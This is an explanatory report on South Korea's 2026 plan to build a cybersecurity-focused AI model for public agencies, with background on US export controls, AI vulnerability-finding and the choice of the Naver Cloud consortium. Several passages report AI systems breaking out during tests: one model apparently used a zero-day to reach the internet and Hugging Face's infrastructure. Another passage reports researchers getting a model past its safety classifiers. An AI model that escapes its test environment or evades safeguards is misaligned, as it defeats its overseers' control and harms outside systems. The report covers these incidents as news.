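# South Korea's plan for a security-focused AI model for the public sector

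## What the minister announced in July 2026

In July 2026 Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's deputy prime minister and minister of science and ICT, announced that the government would develop an AI model specialised in cybersecurity and start using it in the public sector before the end of the year. The model's main task is to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or computer systems that an attacker can use. Bae said the government would build it from AI models that South Korea already had. In September the ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the internet company Naver, to do the work on a schedule that runs into mid-2027.

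Bae described the plan on 16 July, 20 July and 25 August. His descriptions differ somewhat, in ways that affect what would count as keeping the promise.

### From the July briefing to the August cabinet meeting

The first announcement came at a policy briefing chaired by President Lee Jae Myung at the Blue House, the presidential office in Seoul. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, quotes Bae as "pushing to create an AI model specialising in cybersecurity within this year". It would be made by training the country's existing sovereign AI models, which its own firms develop and control, on security-related data. Bae said this was needed because AI makes it easy to find and exploit vulnerabilities, so the country had to prepare its defences. The US government had recently restricted foreign access to several advanced American models.

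At the same briefing Bae set out a second, much larger aim, which was to develop a frontier model, one that ranks with the most capable in the world. 서 (2026), in *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발"*, a report for the news site iNews24, describes the security model as the step for this year and the frontier model as the long-term goal. The standard for comparison was Mythos, a family of models from the American company Anthropic that can find software vulnerabilities at an expert's level and work out routes into a system. Bae told the president that each company in the state's sovereign model project was receiving 753 B200 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train AI models. With about 10,000 GPUs, he said, South Korea could reach Mythos-class performance too. President Lee answered that the government should buy chips as fast as it could, and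 Bae replied that the finance authorities would have to provide the money. Bae had already raised this aim in May, when, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Baek Gung-hoon* (the title is another romanisation of his name), he said the question for the country should be whether it could develop a model on the level of Mythos.

Four days later, on 20 July, Bae gave more details about the security model at a press conference at the government complex in Sejong marking his first year in office (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). He said the ministry had assessed that it could fine-tune the country's existing models, that is, train them further, on security data and "vulnerability scenarios" to produce a model "capable of identifying a wide range of vulnerabilities at the current level of technology". Development had yet to begin, but the government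 planned to use the model in the public sector before the end of the year. Bae also promised an evaluation, in late 2026 or early 2027, of whether private companies could use it.

He again distinguished the frontier model from the security model. He said domestic developers had the equivalent of roughly 500 to 735 GPUs each, whereas a Mythos-class model would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, at a hardware cost of some 3.5 trillion won ($2.37 billion). (The figure reported four days earlier was 753, not 735, so one of the two is probably a transposition error.) He said "nothing has been decided yet" about that investment. *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속...피지컬AI 3년 내 성과"* (서, 2026) covers the same press conference at some length, including the frontier plan and the danger of depending on foreign AI, but does not mention the security model, which the reporter evidently considered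 minor.

The third statement came on 25 August, in a report to the cabinet, after the ministry had opened a competition to find a developer. Bae said the first stage of development would take place in the second half of 2026, for uses such as detecting vulnerabilities. In 2027, further development and investment in data would turn this into an AI-based security system (박, 2026, *배경훈 "AI 모델은 국가 안보"…독자 AI 글로벌 톱티어 도전*, ZDNet Korea).

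The 2027 part of the plan predated the July announcement. On 29 May the ministry had published a plan for dealing with AI-based cyber threats, and The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Launch Joint Public-Private System for AI Cyber Threats* (2026) describes its long-term element as a move to a security system built on the country's own AI "from next year". The July announcement added a working model in 2026. On 16 July Bae spoke without qualification of creating one within the year, but under the August version an early release that a few agencies try out in December would be enough. Nothing in 박's account suggests that Bae presented this as a change, and he may have had a first version in mind all along.

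The ministry was also using AI to look for vulnerabilities before its own model was ready. Its work plan for the second half of the year, presented at the 16 July briefing, included AI-aided checks of telecommunications networks and online platforms. 정 (2026), in *3대 메가 프로젝트 총력, 한국형 챗GPT 올해 나온다*, reports that these checks began in July. The AI was probably at least partly foreign, since the May plan provided for trials of advanced models that the ministry would obtain through international cooperation, beginning with an OpenAI access programme for governments.

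### How a general model becomes a security model

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt for many uses. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A foundation model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, determine what output it produces for a given input. Developers set these numbers in stages.

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage. A training program feeds the model an enormous amount of text, much of it computer code, and has it repeatedly predict the next fragment. The program compares each prediction with the actual next fragment and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the correct one more probable. After a vast number of these corrections, the model can write fluent prose and working code, because predicting text well requires learning much of its structure. Fine-tuning comes later and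 can use the same kind of correction on far fewer examples from one field. It costs a small fraction as much because it starts from the parameters that pre-training produced.

A small example shows what the security model would have to do. Suppose a city office runs a website from which residents download tax certificates, and each certificate has a number. The program behind the site might contain these lines:

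```
def download(user, number):
    if not user.logged_in:
        return "Please log in"
    return certificates[number]
```

The code checks that the visitor has logged in, but it returns any certificate they request without checking whether it belongs to them. A resident whose certificate is number 1041 can request number 1042 and get a neighbour's, and a short script that requests every number would copy the whole archive. The missing check is the vulnerability, and the script that takes advantage of it is an exploit.

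A language model asked to find security flaws in these four lines can trace the value `number` from the visitor's request to the last line, report that the code never checks ownership in between, and write the missing check. Current general-purpose models handle a case this simple easily. Real flaws are harder because the relevant code may be spread across several files among hundreds of thousands of lines, and because a tool that raises many false alarms wastes the time of the people who must check them. Fine-tuning for security would mean training on many worked cases, such as flawed code with its diagnosis and repair. Bae did not explain what he meant by "vulnerability scenarios", but the phrase seems to mean cases like these extended into a sequence: a system, a flaw in it, and the steps an attacker takes to get from the flaw to the data.

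The best models already find software vulnerabilities on a large scale. Anthropic's Glasswing project gives selected organisations access to one so they can examine their own software, and its first report, in May 2026, counted more than 16,000 vulnerabilities in the participants' programs and in open-source code, according to The Asia Business Daily.

Bae's plan, as he stated it in July, skips pre-training, the most expensive stage. That makes a five-month deadline conceivable, since it would be very hard to pre-train a large new model and then adapt it in that time. But a fine-tuned model gets most of its general skill with code and reasoning from the model it is built on, and a few months of training on security examples are unlikely to make up for a weak one. The quality of the result therefore depends a good deal on how strong South Korea's existing models are.

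### The sovereign model project

Those models come mainly from a competition that the government began in 2025 to develop general-purpose foundation models in South Korea. It is officially called the "independent AI foundation model" project, or *dokpamo* for short in Korean. The state supplies the competing teams with GPUs and eliminates some of them through rounds of evaluation. According to Bae's August report, 79 companies and universities and more than 1,000 specialists were taking part. The second evaluation's results were announced on 18 August. The Asia Business Daily's *SKT, LG, and Upstage Pass Second Evaluation of Proprietary AI Foundation Model* (2026) names three successful teams in its headline, but 박 of ZDNet Korea lists four: SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator; LG AI Research, part of the LG group; and two younger companies, Upstage and Motif Technologies. None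 of these teams is led by Naver Cloud, which now leads the work on the security model.

The figures Bae gave the cabinet place these models in the upper middle of the field worldwide. LG's has 750 billion parameters, the most of any South Korean model. Motif's ranked sixth among the world's open models on a general performance score. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, the best South Korean entry scored 47, ahead of the best from Singapore (40), France (30) and Canada (23). That comparison leaves out the United States and China, and the ministry concedes that the sovereign models fall somewhat short of the leading Chinese open ones. None of these figures measures skill at finding vulnerabilities. They make it plausible that fine-tuning could produce a useful security model, but give little reason to think it could produce one close to Mythos.

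In September there was talk that the government might end the project in favour of a single push for a frontier model. Bae replied on Facebook on 30 September that the project would continue and that the country should also attempt a frontier model (정, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “독파모 계속된다…프런티어 AI에도 도전”*). Five days later, *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다* (박, 2026) described a reorganisation under discussion for 2027. One track would aim to surpass the open models of Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The other would adapt the existing sovereign models to particular industries, much as Bae had proposed for security in July.

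### What Bae left open

Bae did not name the model that the ministry would fine-tune. He may have meant more than one, since Park reports that he spoke of existing "models", while Telecompaper's *South Korea plans sovereign cybersecurity AI model by year-end* uses the singular, and Korean nouns don't have to mark the plural. The ministry probably had no particular model in mind, since it invited outside teams to make proposals on 22 July, two days after the press conference. Financial News (2026) reports that two consortia applied, one led by SK Telecom that included Upstage and the other led by Naver Cloud.

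That invitation also described a larger project than Bae had. MLex's *South Korea starts project to develop homegrown AI cybersecurity model* (2026) summarises the ministry's statement as a plan to develop a proprietary foundation model for the country's whole cybersecurity ecosystem. At the press conference, Bae had talked about fine-tuning an existing model and trying it in the public sector first, which suggested a smaller and quicker job. The two descriptions can be reconciled, since a developer may build a specialised foundation model on top of an older one and release it to public bodies before anyone else.

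He did not name any public body either. "The public sector" could mean a central ministry, a local government, a state-owned power company or the agencies that already handle cyber incidents, and these run very different systems. He also did not say how many of them would have to use the model, or for what, before the government could count it as applied.

Bae's only description of the model's performance was the phrase about "a wide range of vulnerabilities". He gave no test, score or rival product for comparison, and no result to support the ministry's assessment that the model was feasible. He never claimed it would reach Mythos-class performance. If that takes 10,000 of the newest chips, as his remarks about the frontier suggest, a model fine-tuned this year on the chips at hand will fall short of it.

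Bae gave no budget for the security model in July. The first indication of the project's size came with the invitation of 22 July, for which Edaily's *정부, ‘사이버 보안 특화 AI’ 개발 착수…GPU 256장 투입* (2026) reports 256 GPUs, about a third of the 753 that Bae said each company in the sovereign model project was receiving. The large sums in the coverage belong to other plans. Bae estimated that the hardware for a frontier model would cost 3.5 trillion won, and by 8 September the ministry was planning to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.49 billion) in a homegrown AI model, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026).

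## Why South Korea wants its own model

The government's case for a home-built security model rests on four claims. AI models now find and exploit vulnerabilities fast enough to change what attackers can do. The best of these models are American, and the US government can cut off foreign users. Public bodies are wary of sending sensitive security data abroad, which limits how useful a foreign model is to them even when they have access. And South Korea faces attackers, above all from North Korea, whose methods a locally trained model might recognise better. Bae and President Lee have argued mainly from the speed of AI attacks and the risk of losing access. The points about data and local threats come more from the trade press and from LG CNS, the LG group's IT services company and a member of the Naver Cloud consortium.

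### How well AI finds and exploits flaws

Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, in April 2026 and started Project Glasswing with about 50 organisations. They had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The press account of the project's first report gives a higher figure of 16,000 vulnerabilities, probably because it includes less serious ones.

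On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has few safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model at the time and all but the most skilled human experts. The Glasswing count is better evidence than Anthropic's description of its own product, because the partners had little reason to exaggerate the number of vulnerabilities in their own software.

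Several models besides Mythos already had part of this ability. In June, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. This result helped Anthropic, which was arguing that Fable 5 posed no special danger. Anthropic also called the flaws simple, so the test is little evidence of whether these models can find difficult ones. But many real systems have simple flaws, like the missing ownership check in the certificate example above, and attackers can find those without Mythos.

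Project Canopy has found such flaws in South Korean public software. The project is an alliance, led by the South Korean security company Theori, that uses AI to check open-source code, public software, schools and hospitals for free. Financial News reported in June that a Canopy pilot had found hundreds of serious vulnerabilities, including in schools' internal systems and the e-government standard framework, a common software base for public services. Canopy reported them to the local governments and agencies concerned, which began emergency repairs. Theori's chief executive, Park Se-jun, said that finding and fixing a flaw had typically taken 90 days and that Canopy aimed to cut this to about seven. Small public bodies often lack the money and engineers to fix a flaw even after a warning, so a model that only finds flaws would lengthen their list of repairs.

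AI systems have also broken into real outside systems by accident during tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models, during a security evaluation, had used a zero-day (a vulnerability with no fix yet) to reach the open internet and the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 이 (2026) adds in the ZDNet Korea article *앤트로픽이 당긴 방아쇠…막오른 국산 AI 보안 경쟁* that models from Anthropic and Meta had also got into real outside systems, partly because the test environments were badly isolated.

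South Korean officials have described the threat fairly cautiously. Lee Sang-jung heads the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), the state body that handles cyber incidents in the private sector. On 15 October he told a parliamentary audit that the arrival of Mythos had shown that AI-driven hacking could become a reality, and what AI-based defence might look like. He did not point to an AI-run attack on South Korea. 방 (2026) reports in *KISA 원장 "AI 대전환 맞아 새로운 보안 위협 직면"* that KISA has since set up an AI security division and a vulnerability management centre.

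The claim that AI finds and exploits flaws quickly is therefore well supported, but it is less clear that this claim supports the plan Bae announced. 이 reports that Bae told the July briefing the existing sovereign models were not good enough to meet the threat. Bae also observed that Mythos solves security problems easily, although Anthropic did not build it for security alone. This suggests that skill at security comes largely from general ability. If so, fine-tuning will close only part of the gap, which may be why Bae also wanted a frontier model.

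### Eighteen days in June

Before June, South Korea was using American models for security work and was about to get better ones. DigitalToday, a technology news site, reported that the ministry had run simulated attacks with Claude Opus 4.7 and planned to share the vulnerabilities it found with domestic experts. Some South Korean companies belonged to an OpenAI programme that offered a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.4. The newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the government had also decided to join OpenAI's cybersecurity consortium.

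On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would extend Glasswing to about 150 new organisations. The ministry confirmed a day later that KISA was among them and had secured access to Mythos, Joyce Lee of Reuters reported. Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom were reportedly also included. The Korea Times (2026) expected KISA to receive Mythos Preview, the April version, along with related tools such as Claude Security.

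This lasted ten days. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, effective immediately. The rule covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

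The US government issued a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 after Amazon found that users could get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. As Anthropic understood it, the bypass amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, which defenders do every day with other models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

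The order mattered to South Korea mainly because it made no exception for allies. One of its two legal grounds was a rule about military-intelligence users in countries of concern such as China and Russia, yet it required a licence for every foreigner. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and a bill pending in Congress would grant the power that the order assumed the department already had. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. A court might have struck it down, but the ruling could easily have come after the order ended.

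Washington relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence rule for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, it lifted them on both models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

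The settlement depended on Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases present and future models, and disclose malicious use of the two models. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the department reserved the right to reinstate the licence rule if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

Another developer besides Anthropic was affected. Also on 26 June, it said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its newest models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the company as OpenAI and the model as GPT-5.6. The request was not an order, and OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step, with wider release to follow within weeks.

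### What South Korea lost, and what it could lose

The order did little immediate damage in South Korea. Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* reported that it had halted the country's part in the project, but the companies had only just joined and were not yet actively using the model. Two days after the letter, the ministry was still establishing the facts.

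KISA may not have lost everything it had been promised. The order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, apparently including Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not clarify this when it opened its Seoul office on 17 June. Shin reports in *Anthropic*, for Edaily, that a company representative declined to say whether Korean Glasswing partners had lost access or on what terms they would get it back. The representative also declined to comment on a Washington Post report that US officials, reviewing the list of early users, had identified a South Korean telecom company that they suspected of ties to China. If that report is right, a South Korean organisation's access can depend on US officials' view of it as well as on general export rules.

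The interruption may also have lasted longer than 18 days for South Korean bodies. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5 among its domestic and international partners. In a one-line update the next day, it said that access to both models was restored, but did not mention partners abroad. Fable 5 was a poor substitute for Mythos 5 because its classifiers block many requests to look for vulnerabilities, including some from people defending their own systems. Anthropic passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. A South Korean agency outside Glasswing could therefore use Fable 5 for most purposes, but only partly for the security work that South Korea's own model is meant to do.

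At the July briefing, President Lee said the country should prepare on the assumption that access will be blocked, and should avoid a situation in which another country guards South Korea's security and then suddenly opens the door.

This is reasonable planning advice, but the events of June support only part of it. They show that the US government can withdraw a model from an ally's agencies within hours, and that it claims the right to do so again. In September, Jeon Eun-suk, who heads the security business at LG CNS, described export controls on new models as recurring (남 (2026), in *"해외 의존엔 한계"…LG CNS, '미토스급' 한국형 보안 AI 개발할 것*). But the summer's record is one order and one request, both in the same month, which is too little to estimate how often this will happen.

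The harm from a future interruption would depend on what the model is being used for. Jeon argued that security work needs constant connection and continuous operation, so a suspension or a change in terms could be critical. That is true of a model that watches a network for intruders, since an attacker may come during the gap, but less true of one that looks for flaws in code. A code audit that stops for 18 days can usually resume afterwards, although flaws go unfixed for longer. Finding vulnerabilities is the main task Bae gave the security model for this year, so Jeon's argument applies more to the AI-based security system Bae wants in 2027.

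The value of a domestic model as insurance also depends on which other models remain available. In June users could still turn to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both of which found the flaws in the Amazon report. A South Korean model would have been useful then only if it was better than these or could be used where they could not. A wider American restriction that also covered these older models would leave fewer alternatives and make even an average domestic model valuable. Bae's plan makes most sense as protection against such a restriction, which the US has not imposed.

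At a press conference in July, Bae said the trend towards government control of frontier models would probably grow stronger, and that the models were "almost like nuclear weapons" (Lee of The Korea Times). He said the United States had moved from promoting open models to more closed ones, and that China, whose companies now publish many of their models, might eventually do the same. On 25 August he told the cabinet that both countries had blocked foreign access to their best models or were discussing it, and that AI models had become national security itself (박 of ZDNet Korea).

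The forecast about China matters because Chinese open models are the obvious alternative to American services. It may not come true, and if China did close its models, South Korea would lose only future versions. Anyone who has downloaded a model's published parameters can keep running it whatever the developer's government decides later. The downloaded models would fall behind as attackers moved on to better ones, perhaps quite quickly. The comparison with nuclear weapons fails here too, since people can copy a published model at almost no cost, though it works better for the handful of models that stay on their developers' own servers.

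The South Korean effort began before Washington's order, but the order clearly sped it up. LG CNS proposed a security model to LG AI Research in April, when, according to Jeon, some people asked why anyone would build one if they could use Mythos. The ministry's May plan also came before the order. On 3 June, when access to Mythos seemed assured, the ministry said it would both use foreign frontier models and strengthen domestic technology. By 20 June, Mythos 5 had been switched off and Financial News was reporting that the government had begun to consider a "Korean Mythos". Park describes the July announcement as part of a wider movement in which Japan, Britain, Canada and the European Union are also investing in domestic models and computing.

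The plan also has a commercial motive. Large foreign security companies work with OpenAI and Anthropic and build the newest models into their products, while South Korean competitors struggle to get the same access. In the Electronic Times article *K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건*, 박 (2026) describes this gap as the background to the project and says the government wants a model that domestic companies can share. South Korean companies face this disadvantage even without government restrictions, which makes it a steadier reason for the plan than the June order.

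### Sending security data abroad

Even if Washington never restricted a model again, public bodies would still have a reason to hesitate to use a foreign company's model. A model has to read the code of the city office's download page to find the missing check. For a larger system, it may also need configuration files, network maps, and logs of who connected and when. If the model runs on a foreign company's servers, all of this may leave the country. The model's answer is also sensitive, since it lists flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

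Another worry is that Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to misuse the model. Each time an agency submitted code, it would have to trust the company's security and the American legal system for a month.

According to the Electronic Times article, public institutions and some private companies limit their use of foreign AI because they fear sending sensitive security data overseas. Jeon, whose company would gain from a domestic alternative, likewise said that foreign cloud services are hard to use in government, finance and medicine. Neither source describes a general legal ban.

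South Korean organisations have used foreign models when they saw a benefit. KISA joined Glasswing, and the ministry ran its simulated attacks with an Anthropic model. Two of the companies now building the domestic model also use Anthropic's products. Naver has given Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to its entire engineering organisation, and LG CNS is rolling out Claude to thousands of employees, as Shin reports. Commercial code is usually less sensitive than a ministry's network logs, so the barrier to using foreign models depends on the data and on who is deciding.

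The arrival of Mythos led South Korea's Financial Services Commission to somewhat relax the rules that keep financial companies' internal systems apart from outside networks. The commission wanted the companies to be able to use AI, in part to defend themselves. *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026) followed a meeting on 22 May at which officials, security chiefs and outside experts discussed the threat from Mythos. The decision doesn't bind public bodies, many of which work on closed networks of their own.

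Concern about data is a sound reason to run a model inside South Korea but not, by itself, to develop one there, because a foreign model with published parameters could run in a South Korean data centre without sending anything abroad. Anthropic's head in South Korea, Choi Ki-young, said in June that the company would look at options for keeping customers' data in the country. That might satisfy an agency worried about where its data goes, but the agency would still depend on an American company that the US government can give orders to. The case for a domestic model is strongest for bodies worried about both their data and losing the service, which are likely to be those with the most sensitive systems.

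### Threats particular to South Korea

Jeon argues that South Korean security companies have spent years collecting attack patterns and incident records linked to North Korea, and that foreign developers would find this material hard to obtain. Overseas customers already subscribe to South Korean threat intelligence partly for its information on the North, she said. LG CNS hopes that a model trained on the same material will sell abroad too. The subscriptions are some evidence that the data is useful, but they don't show that training on it produces a better model.

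Training a model on records of earlier North Korean intrusions would probably help more with recognising attacks than with finding vulnerabilities. Suppose a log shows a login at an odd hour, followed by a program that copies files in an unusual order. Such a model might connect the two and recognise a known group's habits, where a general model would treat them only as signs of a user working late. Knowing the attacker adds little to finding vulnerabilities, because a flaw such as a missing ownership check is the same whoever might exploit it. Foreign models may have been trained on less of the software specific to South Korea, such as the e-government framework, but Canopy found serious flaws in that framework with a combination of models and tools before the security model existed.

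So local data is a better argument for the detection system planned for 2027 than for the vulnerability finder promised this year. Even for detection, a model does not have to be trained on this data to use it. An analyst could give a foreign model the relevant incident records along with the question. But if the model ran on a foreign company's servers, this would mean sending abroad the records that South Korean institutions are least willing to share.

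## How the developer was chosen and what the state provides

The ministry chose the developer in a competition that ran from 22 July to 3 September 2026. Two consortia applied, and a panel of outside experts preferred the one led by Naver Cloud, which gets access to 256 AI chips for up to ten months. In January the ministry had dropped Naver Cloud from the sovereign model project for using components that others had trained, so it matters whether the security model must meet the same standard of independence.

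### What the ministry asked for

The ministry ran the competition with the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), a state agency that supports the technology industry. AI and security companies, universities and research institutes could apply until 21 August, and only one team would win, according to 방 (2026), in *정부, 보안특화 AI 내년 7월까지 개발*. The model had to build on South Korean AI technology and models. Each team could otherwise propose its own method, but had to specify which services it would try the model in and how many.

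The ministry announced three criteria: technical ability and development experience, the development goals, and market potential and wider effects. A separate committee would review the winner's results every five months, ending in July 2027, and would judge them partly on whether the team had met its goals. If those are the goals in the winning proposal, applicants had a reason to propose goals that were ambitious enough to win but achievable within ten months.

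The ministry explained that AI was changing fast and that it wanted to put its available GPUs to use quickly. It would consider follow-on support from 2027. It also aimed for an open-source release, as in its earlier projects for models specialised in other fields.

### From three bids to two

On 2 August, 박 of the Electronic Times reported that none of the large AI companies had yet committed to apply, mainly because the ministry was running several AI competitions at once. The second evaluation in the sovereign model project included a public panel from 8 to 11 August. Applications for another general-purpose programme, "AI for Everyone", closed on 18 August, three days before the security deadline. LG AI Research and Motif were concentrating on the evaluation, SK Telecom was putting AI for Everyone first, and Naver Cloud and Upstage had not decided. The security model was also less attractive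 commercially because it has fewer uses than a general one, and so fewer ways to earn money.

The ministry said it would keep to its schedule and might choose nobody if no applicant met the criteria. Hong Jun-ho, a professor of security engineering at Sungshin Women's University, warned that simultaneous projects could spread the key companies and staff too thinly. He wanted a timetable that gave AI and security companies enough time to form consortia and arrange data sharing.

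The deadline moved to 2 p.m. on 26 August. 이 (2026) reports in *K-미토스 만들자…보안 특화 AI 사업 공모 5일 연장* that, according to a ministry official, changes to the application guide and forms had extended the period automatically. The timing supports this explanation, since 이 dates the new notice to late July, before the press began reporting a shortage of applicants. Even if the extension was a concession, it was a small one, because the original deadline fell on a Friday and the five extra days included only three working days.

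By 12 August, three companies were preparing bids with partners. LG CNS was working with LG AI Research and LG Uplus, the LG group's mobile operator. LG planned to fine-tune EXAONE, LG AI Research's foundation model, on security data, according to *LG CNS, '사이버보안 특화 AI' 도전장⋯SKT·네이버클라우드와 3파전?* (최, 2026). LG CNS would clean and label the data and test the model, while LG Uplus would supply data and run trials. SK Telecom had partnered with security companies including AhnLab, best known for its antivirus software. Naver Cloud's partners included Theori, the company behind Project Canopy.

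On the last day, Naver Cloud and LG CNS submitted a joint application, joined by LG AI Research and LG Uplus. SK Telecom partnered with Upstage, which develops the Solar language models. The alliances surprised people in the industry, one of whom said they had expected a three-way race (최, 2026, *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁⋯네이버클라우드·LG CNS vs SKT·업스테이지 '2파전'*). Naver Cloud announced its alliance the next day. It promised to use the partners' own technology for everything from the model to the infrastructure (Financial News, 2026, *K-AI alliance reshaped around 'security AI'*).

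Both partners had something to gain from the merger. LG AI Research had just passed the second evaluation of the sovereign model project, from which Naver Cloud was excluded, while Naver Cloud could contribute far more chips and its own group of security partners. The project was meant to produce one model but is now producing two because each company brought its own.

The alliances left the panel with fewer options. Three of the four teams still in the sovereign model project were split between two consortia, with LG AI Research in one and SK Telecom and Upstage in the other, so the ministry would have to leave out at least one of them.

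### The decision on 3 September

Experts in AI and cybersecurity from outside the ministry judged both consortia on written proposals and presentations rather than working models. Besides the published criteria, they considered how good and how feasible each development strategy was. The ministry announced the result eight days after the deadline.

It gave two main reasons for the choice, as 박 reports. Naver Cloud had assembled a large consortium of companies, universities and research institutes with strong technology and experience. The experts also liked its strategy of using several agents and harnesses. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code scanner. A harness is the software that connects the model to those tools and manages its work. Money Today's *Naver Cloud Consortium Wins Government's 'Security-Specialized AI' Project* describes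 a plan for several agents to divide a security task among themselves while the harness coordinates them. For example, one agent might look for a missing ownership check in the certificate program, and another might test whether a visitor could exploit it.

These reasons don't show how close the contest was or where SK Telecom's bid fell short. The most visible difference is that SK Telecom's consortium had 13 members, including Upstage, AhnLab and the security company SK Shieldus, while the winning consortium had more than 30. A large consortium can collect more kinds of data and test the model in more places, but it is harder to manage, and the number of members is weak evidence of how well the model will find vulnerabilities.

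Lee Yong-jun, a professor of hacking and security at Far East University, welcomed the decision as a chance for South Korea to have its own model. He regretted that work was starting only in September, when Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already had security models and were still widening their lead. His comments appear in 김 (2026), *보안 특화모델 참여 보안기업들 "역할 아직 분배 안해"*, which also lists the consortium's members.

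### Who is in the consortium

The table groups the members largely as 김 does.

| Function | Members |
|---|---|
| Lead | Naver Cloud |
| AI and technology companies (6) | LG CNS, LG AI Research, LG Uplus, HyperAccel, VIDRAFT, Trillion Labs |
| Security companies and bodies (14) | Theori Korea, S2W, Sands Lab, AI Spera, Logpresso, ESTsecurity, Wins Technet, Sparrow, MarkAny, Jiran Security, Tatum Security, PNP Secure, Hunesion, Financial Security Institute |
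| Users (3) | Korea Aerospace Industries, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, KEPCO KDN |
| Universities and research institutes (9) | Korea University (two laboratories), Seoul National University, KAIST, POSTECH, Chung-Ang University, Daegu University, Korea Institute of Energy Technology, Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information |

Press reports give three different totals for the consortium. The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026) gives 32, which is the number of members besides Naver Cloud, the lead, if Korea University's two laboratories count separately. MLex's *Naver Cloud consortium selected to build South Korea's cybersecurity AI model* (2026) gives 33, which includes Naver Cloud. 장 (2026), in *[인터뷰] 2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것"*, explains that nine further organisations cooperating from outside the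 consortium bring the total to 42. The nine may include the National Security Research Institute, which 최 named as a supporter of the bid in August and which Naver Cloud now describes as an outside body that could check the models.

Naver Cloud and LG AI Research are the main model makers. Financial News' *NAVER Cloud to Develop Government’s ‘Cybersecurity-Specialized AI’... Supported with 256 GPUs* (2026) reports that Naver Cloud has run foundation models on closed networks, including in nuclear power and finance. LG CNS has red teams, which attack systems to test them, and blue teams, which defend them. It also plans to use telecommunications data from LG Uplus.

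The consortium's three users are an aircraft manufacturer, the state-owned operator of the country's nuclear power stations, and the IT subsidiary of the state power company. All three have systems that attackers would value. The consortium does not include KISA or any central ministry or local government, although the government promised the model to the public sector first. The three users can show whether the model works in industry and energy, but their results will be less useful for judging how it would handle a city office's website.

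The panel gave the consortium high marks for its breadth, but on the day of the decision the members had not agreed in detail who would do what. Sands Lab told 김 that it expected to supply security data but was waiting for Naver Cloud's plan. S2W expected to provide threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) and to help test the model. Wins Technet planned to supply records from firewalls and other network equipment.

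Within a week, Naver Cloud had a fuller plan. Its executives said on 9 September that the members would form four working groups, for data, training, evaluation, and trials and wider use. Naver Cloud and LG AI Research would lead the training, while security companies and universities would help with post-training and building agents. Universities and the Financial Security Institute would assess the models' performance and safety. Kim Jin-hwi, the executive in charge of security strategy, said the company had first listed the security functions it needed and then recruited a specialist for each. That account makes the consortium's size look more deliberate, but it doesn't cover the terms on which members will share their data.

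Those terms were still a concern in late November. 박 (2026), in *[사이버보안, 패러다임 전환]〈3〉보안 특화 AI, 사업화 청사진 마련해야*, reports calls for clear rules on how members may use the finished model and divide its revenue. Security companies have collected their attack records over many years, and a model trained on those records could compete with the products they sell. This gives them a reason to hold back their best data, which would make the model worse. An open-source release could strengthen that reason, because companies that contributed nothing, including SK Telecom's partners, could use the model too. But contributors may still find sharing worthwhile if they can build the model into products they sell, as Jiran Security plans to do.

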